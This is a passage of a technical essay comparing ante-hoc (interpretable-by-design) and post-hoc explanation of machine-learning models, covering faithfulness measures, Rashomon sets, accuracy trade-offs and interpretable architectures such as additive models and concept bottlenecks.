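# Ante-hoc and post-hoc explainability: restricting the hypothesis space before or after training

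## The two points at which a model can be made simple

A machine-learning model is a function that a training procedure has fitted to examples. For instance, given records of past loan applicants and whether each of them repaid, the procedure produces a rule that predicts from a new applicant's record whether they will repay. The rule may be short enough to write on a card, or it may be a neural network with millions or billions of fitted numbers, which nobody can follow from input to output by reading the numbers. Explainability is the branch of machine learning that tries to make models understandable to the people who build them, rely on them or answer for them. Many authors say "interpretability" instead, and Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, found three rival positions on how the two words relate.

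A model's builders can make it understandable before or during training, or afterwards. In the ante-hoc approach, they limit what the training procedure may learn to models a person can follow, as when a bank insists on a scoring rule with five questions. In the post-hoc approach, they let the procedure learn whatever predicts best and then describe the result with something simpler, as when a bank trains a large network and gives each rejected applicant a short list of reasons. Both approaches narrow a large set of functions to a small, readable part of it. However, the five-question rule may predict less well, and the list of reasons may misdescribe the network.

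### Choosing a model, choosing an explanation

Statistical learning theory treats training as choosing a function f from a set of candidates, the hypothesis space H. The training procedure usually picks the function with the smallest error on the examples. H might contain every decision tree (a branching series of questions that ends in a prediction) that one can build from the applicants' records, or every neural network of a given shape.

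Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, used this picture to work out how requiring interpretability affects learning. They left "interpretable" undefined and assumed only that somebody can judge whether each member of H is interpretable without looking at the training sample, and that training then picks from the approved subset. Their examples of such subsets include decision trees below a certain depth, neural networks without a hidden layer (which are just linear formulas), and image classifiers for which human annotators find the highlighted image regions sensible. The last set would be hard to write down as a formula, but it is still a subset of H.

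Every training procedure is limited to some subset of all possible functions. An ante-hoc restriction is one that someone imposes to help people understand the model. Dziugaite and colleagues also let the hypothesis space H contain representations of functions, because two different sets of network weights can produce identical outputs, and a person may be able to follow one way of writing a function but not another.

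The simple class is the part of a hypothesis space that a given audience can understand. Short decision trees and linear formulas with few terms are the usual examples. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in a language, for an audience and for a purpose, and changing any of these can change which models count as simple. A tree of depth four may suit a credit officer but be useless to the applicant. The simple class also depends on the kind of data. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that using few variables usually makes a model of tabular data easier to understand, but a photograph classifier that used only a few pixels would hardly be understandable.

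Explaining a trained model is a second choice of the same sort. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, wrote it out for methods that explain one prediction at a time. Take a trained model f, an input x₀, and a neighbourhood, meaning a distribution of inputs around x₀ on which the explanation should hold. Draw perturbed inputs from the neighbourhood, compare f with a candidate g on them, and keep the candidate from the simple class G that does best:

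g* = the g in G that minimises the expected loss between f and g over the neighbourhood of x₀

The training loss compares a function with data, whereas the post-hoc loss compares a candidate explanation with the trained model f. If f belongs to G and the perturbations cover all of its possible inputs, the procedure returns f, so the explanation is the model itself. Otherwise, the explanation must differ from f on some inputs.

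G need not lie inside the model's hypothesis space. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts this with pruning, which shrinks a model within its own family. For example, a decision tree can explain a neural network, even though pruning the network would never produce a decision tree.

### World, model and explanation

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) distinguish the explanation, the model, and the phenomenon that produced the data. The explanation approximates the model, and the model approximates the phenomenon. They define reliability as the match between the model's predictions and the phenomenon's outcomes, which one checks against the world. Faithfulness is the match between the explanation and the model, which one can check without looking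 at the world.

An ante-hoc restriction produces a readable model that serves as its own explanation. Any mismatch is therefore between the model and the world, and the model may predict less well than an unrestricted one would have. A post-hoc restriction leaves the predictions unchanged, but the explanation may not match the model, so readers may have false beliefs about the predictions.

A false belief of this kind is hard to notice because the predictions don't change. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example from the American courts. COMPAS is a proprietary score of how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate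 with race in the data, so a fitted model can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS doesn't use it. The formula is secret, and she claims only that this is possible. That possibility is enough to invalidate ProPublica's inference, because a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different features.

Oh and Jin add that even if a model is reliable and its explanation is faithful, the phenomenon may not work the way the model does, because a model can predict outcomes from correlations that play no part in producing them. Their argument concerns opaque models in science, but it seems to apply to transparent models too. For example, a short, readable formula that predicts a disease from a postcode is not evidence that postcodes cause the disease.

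### Measuring faithfulness and simplicity

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes on a stated set of inputs or interventions. The set must be stated because the same explanation can match closely on one set and poorly on another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) generalizes this requirement. It measures an explanation's quality by its expected error, which requires specifying the questions about the model that the explanation should answer, how often each comes up, and how to score a wrong answer.

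*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collects the formulas in use. Where the explanation is a function, the usual measure averages some loss between f(x) and g(x) over the chosen inputs. For a classifier, this can simply be the share of inputs on which the two agree. A list of important features has no outputs, so researchers test it by altering inputs. To measure comprehensiveness, they reset the top-ranked features to a neutral baseline value, which should change the model's output considerably if the list is right. To measure sufficiency, they keep those features and reset all the others, which should barely change the output. Both results depend heavily on the choice of baseline.

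A model and its surrogate can also be compared by their gradients. A model's gradient at an input lists how fast the output changes as each input variable changes, and many explanations of image classifiers are pictures of this gradient. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) defines the explanation gap as the squared difference between the model's gradients and its surrogate's, summed over the inputs.

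The strictest standard is exact equality, g(x) = f(x) for every x in the domain of interest. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* distinguishes this from agreement on a sample. Even 90 per cent agreement, as Rudin observes, means that one explanation in ten is wrong, and the reader cannot tell which.

An explanation is simpler when it takes less effort to understand, and the way to measure this depends on the explanation's form. A tree can be measured by its depth, a linear formula by its number of non-zero coefficients, and a set of rules by its number of rules or conditions. Feature importances can be converted to shares of their total and measured by entropy, which is zero when one feature has all the importance and about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) when four features share it equally. Mehrpanah and colleagues measure the simplicity of a picture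 of gradients by its smoothness. They split the picture into slow and fast variation across the image and take the average frequency, so a lower number means a smoother and simpler picture.

All of these are proxies for how complex a reader finds an explanation. Subhash and colleagues concede that entropy may not track what people find complex, and hold that only user studies can really measure this. They also describe a measure that links faithfulness and simplicity, called effective complexity, which is the smallest number of features that must be kept for the model's expected loss to stay within a set tolerance. The tolerance sets the minimum faithfulness, and the number of features measures how simple an explanation can be while meeting it.

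### Architectures, regularisers, surrogates and filters

An architecture restricts the hypothesis space outright. Whoever trains only trees of depth three will get a tree of depth three. A regulariser leaves every function in H available and adds a penalty to the training objective, so that a complicated function wins only if it predicts enough better to outweigh the penalty. Rudin and colleagues put both into one formula:

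minimise, over f in the hypothesis space, average loss(f) + C × penalty(f), subject to a constraint on f

The choice of architecture is a constraint, and the number C sets how much accuracy to give up for a given gain in simplicity. The two are more closely related than they look. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) starts from constraints that must hold exactly and replaces each with a weighted penalty in the objective, which grows when the model violates the constraint. Such penalties push a model toward the simple class, but guaranteeing that it gets there takes a different method.

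A surrogate is a simpler function fitted to a trained model's behaviour to explain it. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) defines the goal as minimising a faithfulness loss on the intended inputs plus λ times a complexity penalty. This is the training formula with the model in place of the data and λ in place of C.

A filter removes part of an explanation, usually its rapid variation, without explicitly fitting anything. SmoothGrad, for instance, adds random noise to many copies of an image, computes the gradient for each copy and averages the results, which removes much of the grain from the gradient image. Mehrpanah and colleagues regard such averaging as an implicit surrogate, since the smoothed gradient describes some smoother function. Nobody has written that function down or tested its accuracy.

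### An illustration: a line and a ripple

The following example is invented, and small enough to work through by hand. A model takes one number x between 0 and 2π and has learned

f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x)

which is a straight climb with fifty small ripples on it. The simple class consists of straight lines, and the obvious candidate is g(x) = x.

The line and the model give almost the same outputs. They differ by 0.1 sin(50x), which is never more than 0.1, and the mean squared difference is 0.01 × ½ = 0.005. The line accounts for about 99.8 per cent of the variance in the model's outputs, and on an ordinary plot the ripple would only make the line look slightly thicker. Their slopes differ much more. The line's slope is 1 everywhere, while the model's slope is 1 + 5 cos(50x), which runs from −4 to 6, and the mean squared difference is 25 × ½ = 12.5. This error is larger because taking the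 slope multiplies the height of the ripple by 50 and its mean square by 2,500.

What these numbers cost depends on where the line goes.

| Mean squared mismatch | Line learned instead of f | f kept, line offered as its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| World and model, outputs, if the ripple is in the world | 0.005 | 0 |
| World and model, outputs, if the world is a straight line | 0 | 0.005 |
| Model and explanation, outputs | 0 | 0.005 |
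| Model and explanation, slopes | 0 | 12.5 |

Suppose the training procedure could choose only lines and returned g. If the ripple is real, g predicts slightly worse than f, and anyone who takes its slope for the slope of the true relationship will be badly wrong. If the ripple was noise that f had picked up from its sample, g is the better model. In both cases g is the model in use, so a person who reads "slope 1" off the line is right about that model.

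Now suppose f stays in use and the line serves only as its explanation. The predictions do not change. The line is a safe guide to f's approximate output at a given x and to the effect of large steps. Between x = 1 and x = 2, for example, the line rises by 1 and the model's output by 0.976. But the line is wrong about small steps. At x = 3.204, adding 0.02 to x raises the line by 0.02 but lowers the model's output by about 0.065. The model's slope is negative on about 44 per cent of the range, and there even the direction of the line is wrong.

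A filter would not help, because averaging the model's slope over a window one ripple wide gives exactly 1, the same slope as the line, and leaves the same gap of 12.5. Whether the line is faithful to f therefore depends on which outputs, or which changes of input, the explanation is for.

### The dilemma and an objection to its terms

Someone who needs both good predictions and a true account of them therefore seems to face a risk either way. Restricting the model before training may make its predictions worse, and explaining it afterwards may misdescribe it. Rudin argues that the post-hoc risk is unavoidable for a model that nobody can read, because an explanation faithful everywhere would equal the model, and then nobody would need the original. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, similarly conjecture that a function admits useful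 local explanations at every input only if it is already simple. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the weaker claim that post-hoc methods can succeed, but that standard practice does not guarantee it because training did not prepare the model to support them.

The word "dilemma" comes from Mehrpanah and colleagues, who write of the "traditional ante-hoc vs. post-hoc explainability dilemma" and propose to recast it as two independent axes, one for the complexity of an explanation and one for the gap that the explanation method introduces. Subhash and colleagues had earlier described the tension as a conflict between faithfulness and complexity, and noted that it disappears when the model is simple enough to be its own explanation. There is also no dilemma when a readable model predicts as well as an unreadable one.

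Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, call the line between ante-hoc and post-hoc vague, because a transparent model may still need processing before a person can use it. For example, a decision tree can be fully visible but too large to understand until someone extracts a few short rules from it after training. A linear formula with few terms is no help if the terms are features that another system computed and no one can interpret. People can also misinterpret a readable tree. Sokol and Vogt cite a 2022 study by Bell and colleagues in which people looking for the most important feature in a tree tended to choose the one in its first question, which is not necessarily the most important.

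Some explanations produced after training are entirely true of the model, so the distinction is vague in this direction too. For example, an algorithm can read a counterfactual, a statement of what change in the input would have altered the prediction, directly from two adjacent leaves of a decision tree. Sokol and Vogt prefer to ask whether an explanation gets its information from the model itself or from a separate stand-in. Zhong likewise uses one set of roles to describe both readable models and post-hoc methods, and treats the recipient's understanding as an empirical question that making a model's workings visible does not settle.

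The objection succeeds against "ante-hoc" and "post-hoc" as names for kinds of model. The terms are still useful as names for operations carried out before training ends or afterwards, and a project can use both. A post-hoc operation introduces a mismatch if it alters what it reports. The path that one applicant's record took through a large tree is a post-hoc extract with no mismatch for that applicant, while a line fitted to a network has a mismatch that someone must measure. The ripple function is a borderline case. Its formula fills half a line, and a reader who knows some trigonometry can follow all of it. It needs an explanation only for people who cannot see the formula or could not read it.

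## Testing whether a simple model costs accuracy

A project has to choose between readability and accuracy only if readable models predict worse than unreadable ones, so it should first find out whether they do. Statistical learning theory describes the conditions under which accuracy falls. Comparing the models on held-out data (examples not used in training) shows whether it has fallen in a particular case.

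### Approximation error and estimation error

Dziugaite and colleagues compare training over all of H with training over the approved subset, H_I. Both use empirical risk minimisation, which picks the function that makes the fewest mistakes on the m training examples.

What matters in use is the risk R(h), the probability that a classifier h gets a new example wrong. Write R*(H) for the lowest risk of any classifier in H. The risk of the classifier h that training picks then splits into two parts:

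R(h) = R*(H) + (R(h) − R*(H))

The first part is the approximation error, which depends only on the class, so more data cannot reduce it. The second part is the estimation error, which arises because a classifier can do well on the training sample by luck.

A restriction can raise the approximation error but never lower it, because the best classifier in H_I also belongs to H. It tends to lower the estimation error. Let g be the largest gap between training error and risk for any classifier in the class. The chosen classifier's risk is at most g above its training error, its training error is no higher than the best classifier's, and the best classifier's training error is at most g above its own risk. The estimation error is therefore at most 2g. Because g is a maximum over the class, removing classifiers cannot raise it. With high probability, g is at most of the order of √(d/m), where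 d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. These are upper limits, so a restriction does not guarantee a lower estimation error.

The effect on accuracy depends on whether the restriction removes more estimation error than it adds in approximation error. If the training examples far outnumber d, there is little estimation error to remove, so accuracy falls unless H_I contains a classifier as good as the best in H. With fewer examples, the restriction may remove enough estimation error for the simple model to predict better. It may not do so on easy problems, where H contains a nearly perfect classifier and its estimation error can shrink in proportion to d/m instead of √(d/m). For d/m = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 0.01 instead of 0.1. A simple class without such a classifier learns at the slower rate, and its smaller d may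 not make up for this.

In the example of the line and the ripple, the line loses 0.005 to approximation error when the ripple is real. It gains 0.005 when the ripple is fitted noise, because it avoids the rippled model's estimation error.

Even a real ripple may not be worth learning. Suppose outcomes scatter around the true curve with variance σ², and someone fits a line plus a sine wave of frequency 50 whose height is free. In least squares with m examples, each free coefficient adds about σ²/m to the expected squared error, so including the wave reduces the expected error only when m exceeds 200σ². Someone who doesn't know the frequency and includes sine and cosine terms for every frequency from 1 to 50 has 100 extra coefficients and needs about 20,000σ² examples. With σ = 1 and 2,000 examples, the line would predict better than this larger model.

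Restricting a model's form can also make training computationally harder. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule that predicts "yes" when any one of three lists of conditions holds in full. Such a rule is fairly readable, but no algorithm can reliably learn one in a reasonable (polynomial) time unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. Learning becomes easy if the algorithm may instead produce a long list of three-way "or" statements that must all hold. Every rule of the original kind is equivalent to such a list, and an algorithm can find a suitable one quickly. However, 20 yes/no variables give 64,000 candidate statements, so the result may be unreadable, and the guarantee requires a number of examples that grows with the cube of the number of variables. A short rule may therefore fit the data perfectly and still be infeasible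 to find, so a failed search for a simple model is only weak evidence that none exists.

### When many models are almost equally good

It would help to know in advance whether the search is likely to succeed. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many datasets admit a multitude of different models with about the same error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the effect into something measurable. Their Rashomon set contains every model whose training loss is within a tolerance θ of the best:

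Rashomon set = all f in H with training loss(f) ≤ lowest training loss in H + θ

The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in the hypothesis space that are nearly as good as the best one.

Their argument that a large Rashomon set contains simple models is geometric. Suppose that, under some distance between functions, every model in the set is within δ of a simple model. If B non-overlapping balls of radius δ fit inside the set, each ball contains a different simple model, because its centre is within δ of one. The set therefore contains at least B simple models, and this lower bound rises with the size of the set because a larger set has room for more balls.

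The argument assumes that the loss changes smoothly, so that functions close to a good one are also good. It also assumes that the simple models are spread throughout the complex space. If they are all clustered in one region, even a large set of good functions may contain none of them. Approximation theory shows that they are spread out for some pairs of classes. For example, step functions with enough steps can approximate any bounded, reasonably smooth function of one variable. But that may take more steps than a reader can follow, and Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify on real data.

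Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, object that nobody has shown that Rashomon sets are large in every domain, or that large sets contain simple models. They add that a model known to exist can still be hard to find, since finding even an optimal decision tree is NP-hard.

In one of the 2019 theorems, the simple class is a random draw from the complex one. If 1 per cent of 100,000 models are good, 526 random draws are enough for the guarantee to hold with 99 per cent probability. But the ratios that Semenova and colleagues call large in their experiments are about 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ per cent, or roughly one good model in 10³⁹. There are only about 3 × 10¹¹ full trees of depth three on 20 yes/no variables, and that many random draws would almost certainly miss every good model. When small trees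 do well on such data, they must be far better placed than a random sample. The argument that a simple model will be accurate therefore depends mainly on the assumption about spread, and less on the ratio than its name suggests.

Semenova and colleagues ran five algorithms on each of 38 classification datasets from the public UCI repository. The algorithms were logistic regression, single decision trees, random forests, gradient-boosted trees (which, like forests, combine many trees) and support vector machines. They estimated the Rashomon ratio among trees of depth seven by sampling 250,000 trees for each split of the data, with θ set to 5 percentage points. Wherever the ratio was large, the five algorithms performed within about 5 points of one another, and test results were within about 5 points of training results. The algorithms also performed similarly on some datasets where the ratio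 was small.

These results support running several standard algorithms before searching for an optimal simple model. Running them takes much less effort than the search, and if they all score about the same, the search is probably worthwhile. However, 5 points is a generous definition of "about the same", since a lender or a hospital may care about a difference of one point.

### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

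Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, suggest why large ratios are common in medicine, lending and criminal justice. Outcomes in these fields are partly random. For example, whether a released prisoner is arrested again within two years depends on events that no record contains. This noise makes a model's loss more variable, so training results predict performance on new cases less reliably. An analyst who notices this in validation moves to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees. A larger share of the models in that class are good, because adding complexity increases the number of bad models faster than the number of good ones.

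They checked the last step on 19 datasets, using trees of depth one to seven and linear models with one to four variables. The ratio fell as the models became more complex. They also added label noise to 12 datasets, flipping up to 25 per cent of the outcomes at random and repeating each noise level 25 times. The number of depth-four trees in the Rashomon set rose on average, although the hypothesis space had not changed. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger sets is mostly experimental, though they proved the link for ridge regression, a penalised linear method, when the noise is in the inputs.

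Flipping labels should enlarge the Rashomon set because it shrinks the differences between models' measured errors. If a model is wrong with probability e and each label flips with probability ρ, the model's measured error becomes e + ρ(1 − 2e). For two models with errors of 10 and 18 per cent, flipping 20 per cent of the labels raises the errors to 26 and 30.8 per cent, which reduces the gap from 8 points to 4.8. With a tolerance of 5 points, the worse model now enters the Rashomon set.

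How to interpret the smaller gap depends on where the noise comes from. If the flips are clerical mistakes, the second model is still 8 points worse at predicting the correct labels, and the gap measured on the noisy data understates the difference. If the outcome itself is random, no cleaner labels exist, and the smaller gap is the real one. Anyone who relies on noise to justify a simple model should therefore know what caused it.

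### Breiman's Occam dilemma and Rudin's reply

Contrary to what these results suggest, Breiman wrote in the same 2001 paper, "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods," and called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman's two observations generally do not hold together. Where many models are about equally good, some of them are likely to be simple, so choosing a simple one sacrifices little accuracy. She thinks Breiman saw a conflict because his simple models were too weak. In a linear model, risk must rise or fall with age at a constant rate, whereas an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each variable, can let risk fall and then level off. His trees came from CART,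 a 1984 algorithm that chooses one question at a time and never optimises the whole tree. In her view, he judged all trees by the results of this one algorithm.

Rudin also recalls the commentator Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair, Isaac. He reported that his models performed the same on test data with anywhere from 27 to 36 characteristics, and that his scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman called this an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm. She cites her own work from 2007 onwards on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, where boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression. These are individual cases reported by people who favour simple models, but they show that Breiman's rule has exceptions in commercially important data.

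A larger comparison, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), supports half of Rudin's diagnosis. It tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, 137 with a numerical outcome and 79 with a yes/no outcome. On numerical outcomes, explainable boosting machines, a kind of additive model, ranked first, and linear models ranked near the bottom. Anyone who tries only a linear model may therefore greatly overestimate how much accuracy they lose by using a simple model. On yes/no outcomes, explainable boosting machines kept only a slight lead, and most of the other methods, including a second kind of additive model, were hard to tell apart.

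The results for trees gave Rudin's account less support. Trees optimised as a whole were much smaller than greedily built ones, but they predicted slightly less well and took roughly 100 times longer to train. On this evidence, optimisation makes a tree easier to read without making it more accurate. Billa and colleagues limited the depth of the greedy trees to six, so their result doesn't cover very large trees.

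Rudin restricts her claim to noisy problems. She grants that very complex networks dominate vision and language, where the input almost fully determines the label, as a photograph determines whether it shows a chair. We would expect this from the error split, because with abundant data and a nearly perfect classifier somewhere in H, a restriction removes little estimation error and can add a lot of approximation error. Crook and colleagues argue that the patterns in these domains are too intricate for hand-made features, since decades of work with such features fell short of what networks later achieved by learning their own. The usual simple classes will probably not be accurate enough for raw images or text.

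### Boosted trees are no longer the standard to match

Rudin writes that complex neural networks have not noticeably improved results on many noisy tabular problems, because they can't. Results from 2025 and 2026 put this in doubt. A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on a huge number of tables, usually synthetic ones. It takes a new table's labelled rows as context and predicts the labels of the other rows without further training.

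The usual benchmark is TabArena, which rates methods on 51 datasets using Elo, the chess rating system, with a default random forest fixed at 1000. In June 2025, *TabArena* (2025) reported scores of 1569 for RealMLP, a neural network, and 1532 for LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, both tuned and ensembled, with overlapping uncertainty intervals. By September 2026, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported 1866 for the foundation model of that name and 1382 for tuned CatBoost, another boosted-tree method, with intervals far apart. On the standard Elo scale, a 484-point gap means the foundation model should beat CatBoost about 94 per cent of the time.

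Elo ratings depend on which model wins, regardless of the margin. *TabTune* (2025) reports that the foundation models of late 2025 are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. That gain is modest and falls within the 5-point tolerance of the 2019 experiments, so evidence that simple models are within 5 points of boosted trees cannot show that they match the best models now available.

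The error split suggests that the gain comes from lower estimation error. A simple class has low estimation error because it contains few functions. A foundation model can achieve low estimation error by learning from other tables which patterns are plausible, while still being able to represent complicated functions. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *TabAbax* that improving only the synthetic pretraining tables raised their model's rating on numerical outcomes by 228 Elo points. Dziugaite and colleagues compared two procedures that learn only from the sample at hand, so their argument that simplicity can improve accuracy on small datasets is weaker when the alternative is a pretrained model.

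Despite these results, Rudin could still be right about a particular noisy dataset. An average over 51 datasets can include many on which the complex model gains nothing, and no model can predict an outcome that is random given the inputs. The gap between a foundation model and boosted trees doesn't measure the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model, since both are opaque. Billa and colleagues compared interpretable models only with one another, though they cite a study of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off. A project has to use its own data to measure how much accuracy a simple model would lose.

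### Making the comparison

Before looking at the training data, a project team should decide which models count as readable for the intended audience and how much accuracy it would give up to use one. The guarantees of Dziugaite and colleagues hold only if the judgement of readability doesn't depend on the training sample. The team should state the acceptable loss of accuracy in units that matter to the project, such as bad loans or missed diagnoses.

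The project should then fit strong models of both kinds. The opaque models should include at least a tuned boosted ensemble and a current tabular foundation model. The readable ones should include an additive model, an optimised tree and a sparse linear formula, since testing only the linear formula may repeat what Rudin considers Breiman's mistake. Crook and colleagues add that both kinds should get comparable development time, because otherwise the comparison would mostly measure effort. The project can use validation data to choose the best model of each kind, but it should keep a separate test set for the final comparison, because models tend to look better than they are on the data used to select them.

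The two final models, one readable and one opaque, should be tested on the same cases. The difference in their error rates depends only on the cases that exactly one of them gets wrong. Suppose there are 2,000 held-out loan applicants. The readable model alone misclassifies 90 of them and the opaque model alone misclassifies 70, so the readable model makes 20 more errors, a difference of 1 percentage point. The standard error of the difference is about √(90 + 70)/2000, or 0.63 points, which gives a 95 per cent interval from −0.2 to 2.2 points.

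If the project had decided to accept a loss of up to 3 points, it can use the readable model, but if its limit was 2 points, the test is inconclusive. The interval includes both zero and losses above 2 points, so it doesn't show that the two models are equally accurate. With 8,000 applicants and the same proportions, the interval would run from 0.4 to 1.6 points, and the readable model would be measurably less accurate but within either limit. Repeating the comparison with different training samples shows how much of the difference is due to chance in a single training run, which this interval doesn't account for.

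If the whole interval lies above the limit, the readable candidates lose too much accuracy, and the team can either try a richer class of simple models or keep the opaque model and explain it.

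## Restricting the architecture before training

If a team's simple models lose too much accuracy, it can loosen the restriction before giving it up. Several designs lie between a five-question scorecard and an unrestricted network. The looser ones leave more of the function unrestricted, so they can represent more functions. A guarantee about the part a design makes simple doesn't extend to the rest, so readers need to know which part that is.

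### Linear scores and optimised trees

A sparse linear score is the tightest design in common use:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ, with few terms and often whole-number weights

A lender might give 2 points for a missed payment in the past year, 1 point for an account less than two years old, and 1 point for a loan above half the applicant's yearly income. It would refuse anyone with 3 points or more. Applicants can recompute the decision and see what would have changed it. The tradeoff is that a missed payment always adds 2 points, whatever else is in the record.

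In a decision tree, the answer to one question can change how much another matters. The tree's prediction for an input x is the value at the leaf that x reaches. Anyone who meets the conditions on the path to that leaf gets the same prediction, whatever the rest of their record contains.

An optimised tree comes from searching over whole trees for the one that minimises training error plus a penalty on the number of leaves. A greedy algorithm such as CART can go wrong because it chooses each question for its immediate benefit. Suppose the outcome is "yes" when exactly one of two independent, equally common conditions holds. Asking about either condition alone leaves "yes" and "no" evenly split, so neither question has an immediate benefit, and the greedy algorithm may start instead with an irrelevant variable that happens to correlate with the outcome in the sample. A search over whole trees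 finds the correct tree with four leaves, but it has far more candidates to consider, which helps explain the hundredfold increase in training time that Billa and colleagues measured.

In both designs, every part of the function is visible, so any opacity comes from the inputs. For example, one input may be a rating that another company computed by a secret method.

### Additive models

A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

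f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d)

A variable's effect still can't depend on the other variables. Suppose a model of motor insurance claims has b = −2.0 and gives one driver +0.30 for age, +0.25 for claims history and −0.10 for the age of the car. The sum, −1.55, is the logarithm of the expected number of claims a year, so the model predicts e^(−1.55), or about 0.21 claims a year. If a better claims history lowered its term from 0.25 to 0.05, the prediction would fall by 18 per cent, whatever the age of the driver or the car.

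Each curve can be a neural network, and readers don't need to understand its weights because they can see a function of one variable on a single plot. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, built such a model and tested it on 163,212 Belgian motor policies. They also allowed functions of two variables, which can be shown as heat maps. To keep the model small, they first trained ten versions and dropped four variables whose curves were almost flat, including the policyholder's sex. They then tried all 21 pairs of the remaining seven variables and kept five of the pairs.

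An insurer expects predicted claims to rise as a driver's claims record worsens. To guarantee this, Laub and colleagues modelled that variable with connected straight segments instead of a network. After every training step, the algorithm moved the heights of the segments to the nearest values that never decreased as the record worsened. They used a penalty to encourage the curves for the other variables to be smooth, but the penalty does not guarantee smoothness.

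On the held-out fifth of the policies, the additive model's loss was 37.88, against 37.95 for an unrestricted neural network, 37.98 for boosted trees and 38.03 for the linear formula that insurers traditionally use. (The loss is the negative log-likelihood in hundredths, and lower is better.) The additive model's loss was only 0.2 per cent lower than the network's, on a single split and without uncertainty intervals. This is too little to show that it predicts better, but there is no sign that the restriction reduced accuracy.

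The heat maps make the model harder to read than it appears from the formula. Three of the five involve the age of the car, so to find its effect, a reader must consult one curve and three heat maps. The division into curves is also partly a convention, because adding 1 to one curve and subtracting 1 from another leaves every prediction unchanged. Laub and colleagues therefore made each curve average zero and penalised overlap between the curves and the heat maps. Even so, when two variables rise and fall together, the data may not determine which curve should include their shared effect.

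### Coefficients that depend on the input

A self-explaining network keeps the appearance of a linear formula but lets its coefficients vary:

f(x) = b + θ₁(x)x₁ + … + θ_d(x)x_d

An unrestricted network computes the coefficients θ from the whole input. For any applicant, the products θᵢ(x)xᵢ and the constant b add up exactly to the prediction, but how the network arrived at those coefficients remains opaque. Alvarez Melis and Jaakkola proposed the design in 2018, and *B-cos LM* (2025) cites their paper as one source for the broader idea that complex networks can be read as generalised linear models.

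The form θ(x)x alone restricts almost nothing, because any function f of one variable can be written this way, with θ(x) = f(x)/x, wherever x is not zero. For the function x + 0.1 sin(50x), the coefficient at x = 3.204 is about 1.0007, and multiplying it by x gives the correct output. Yet the slope there is about −4, so anyone who takes the coefficient as the effect of a small increase in x gets even the direction wrong. Alvarez Melis and Jaakkola dealt with this by penalising coefficients that differ from the model's gradient, so the penalty, rather than the architecture, makes the coefficients informative.

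Laub and colleagues included a network of this form, LocalGLMnet, in their insurance comparison. Its loss of 37.97 was close to that of the unrestricted network.

### Concept bottlenecks

A coefficient for each pixel of a photograph would mean little to most people. A concept bottleneck avoids this by sending every prediction through a layer of variables that people have named and labelled:

x → ĉ = g(x) → ŷ = h(ĉ)

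For a bird photograph, the encoder g might give "black wings" a score of 0.9, and h predicts the species from such scores alone. If h is linear, the prediction is a weighted sum of the concept scores. A user can compare the scores with the photograph, correct any that are wrong and see how the prediction changes. Researchers call this correction an intervention.

The design simplifies only h. The encoder is still an ordinary deep network, and the architecture doesn't show how it turned the pixels into a score of 0.9. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) cites a 2021 finding by Margeloiu and colleagues that an accurate concept score may still rely on features unrelated to the concept.

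Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, restricted the last step without using named concepts. They passed the internal features of trained language models to simple classifiers, such as one that predicts the most common label among the most similar training examples. Accuracy differed significantly from the original model's in 12 to 27 per cent of comparisons, and some of those differences favoured the simple classifier. A reader can see which training examples determined a prediction, but not why the network's features made those examples similar to the new case.

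Designers of concept bottlenecks can choose how to train the two parts, as Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, set out. In independent training, h learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, g learns first and h then learns from its scores. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

λ × concept loss + prediction loss

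With λ = 0, this is ordinary training of an unrestricted network. The designer also decides whether g passes on the probabilities (a soft bottleneck) or rounds them to 0 or 1 first (a hard bottleneck).

### How concept scores leak

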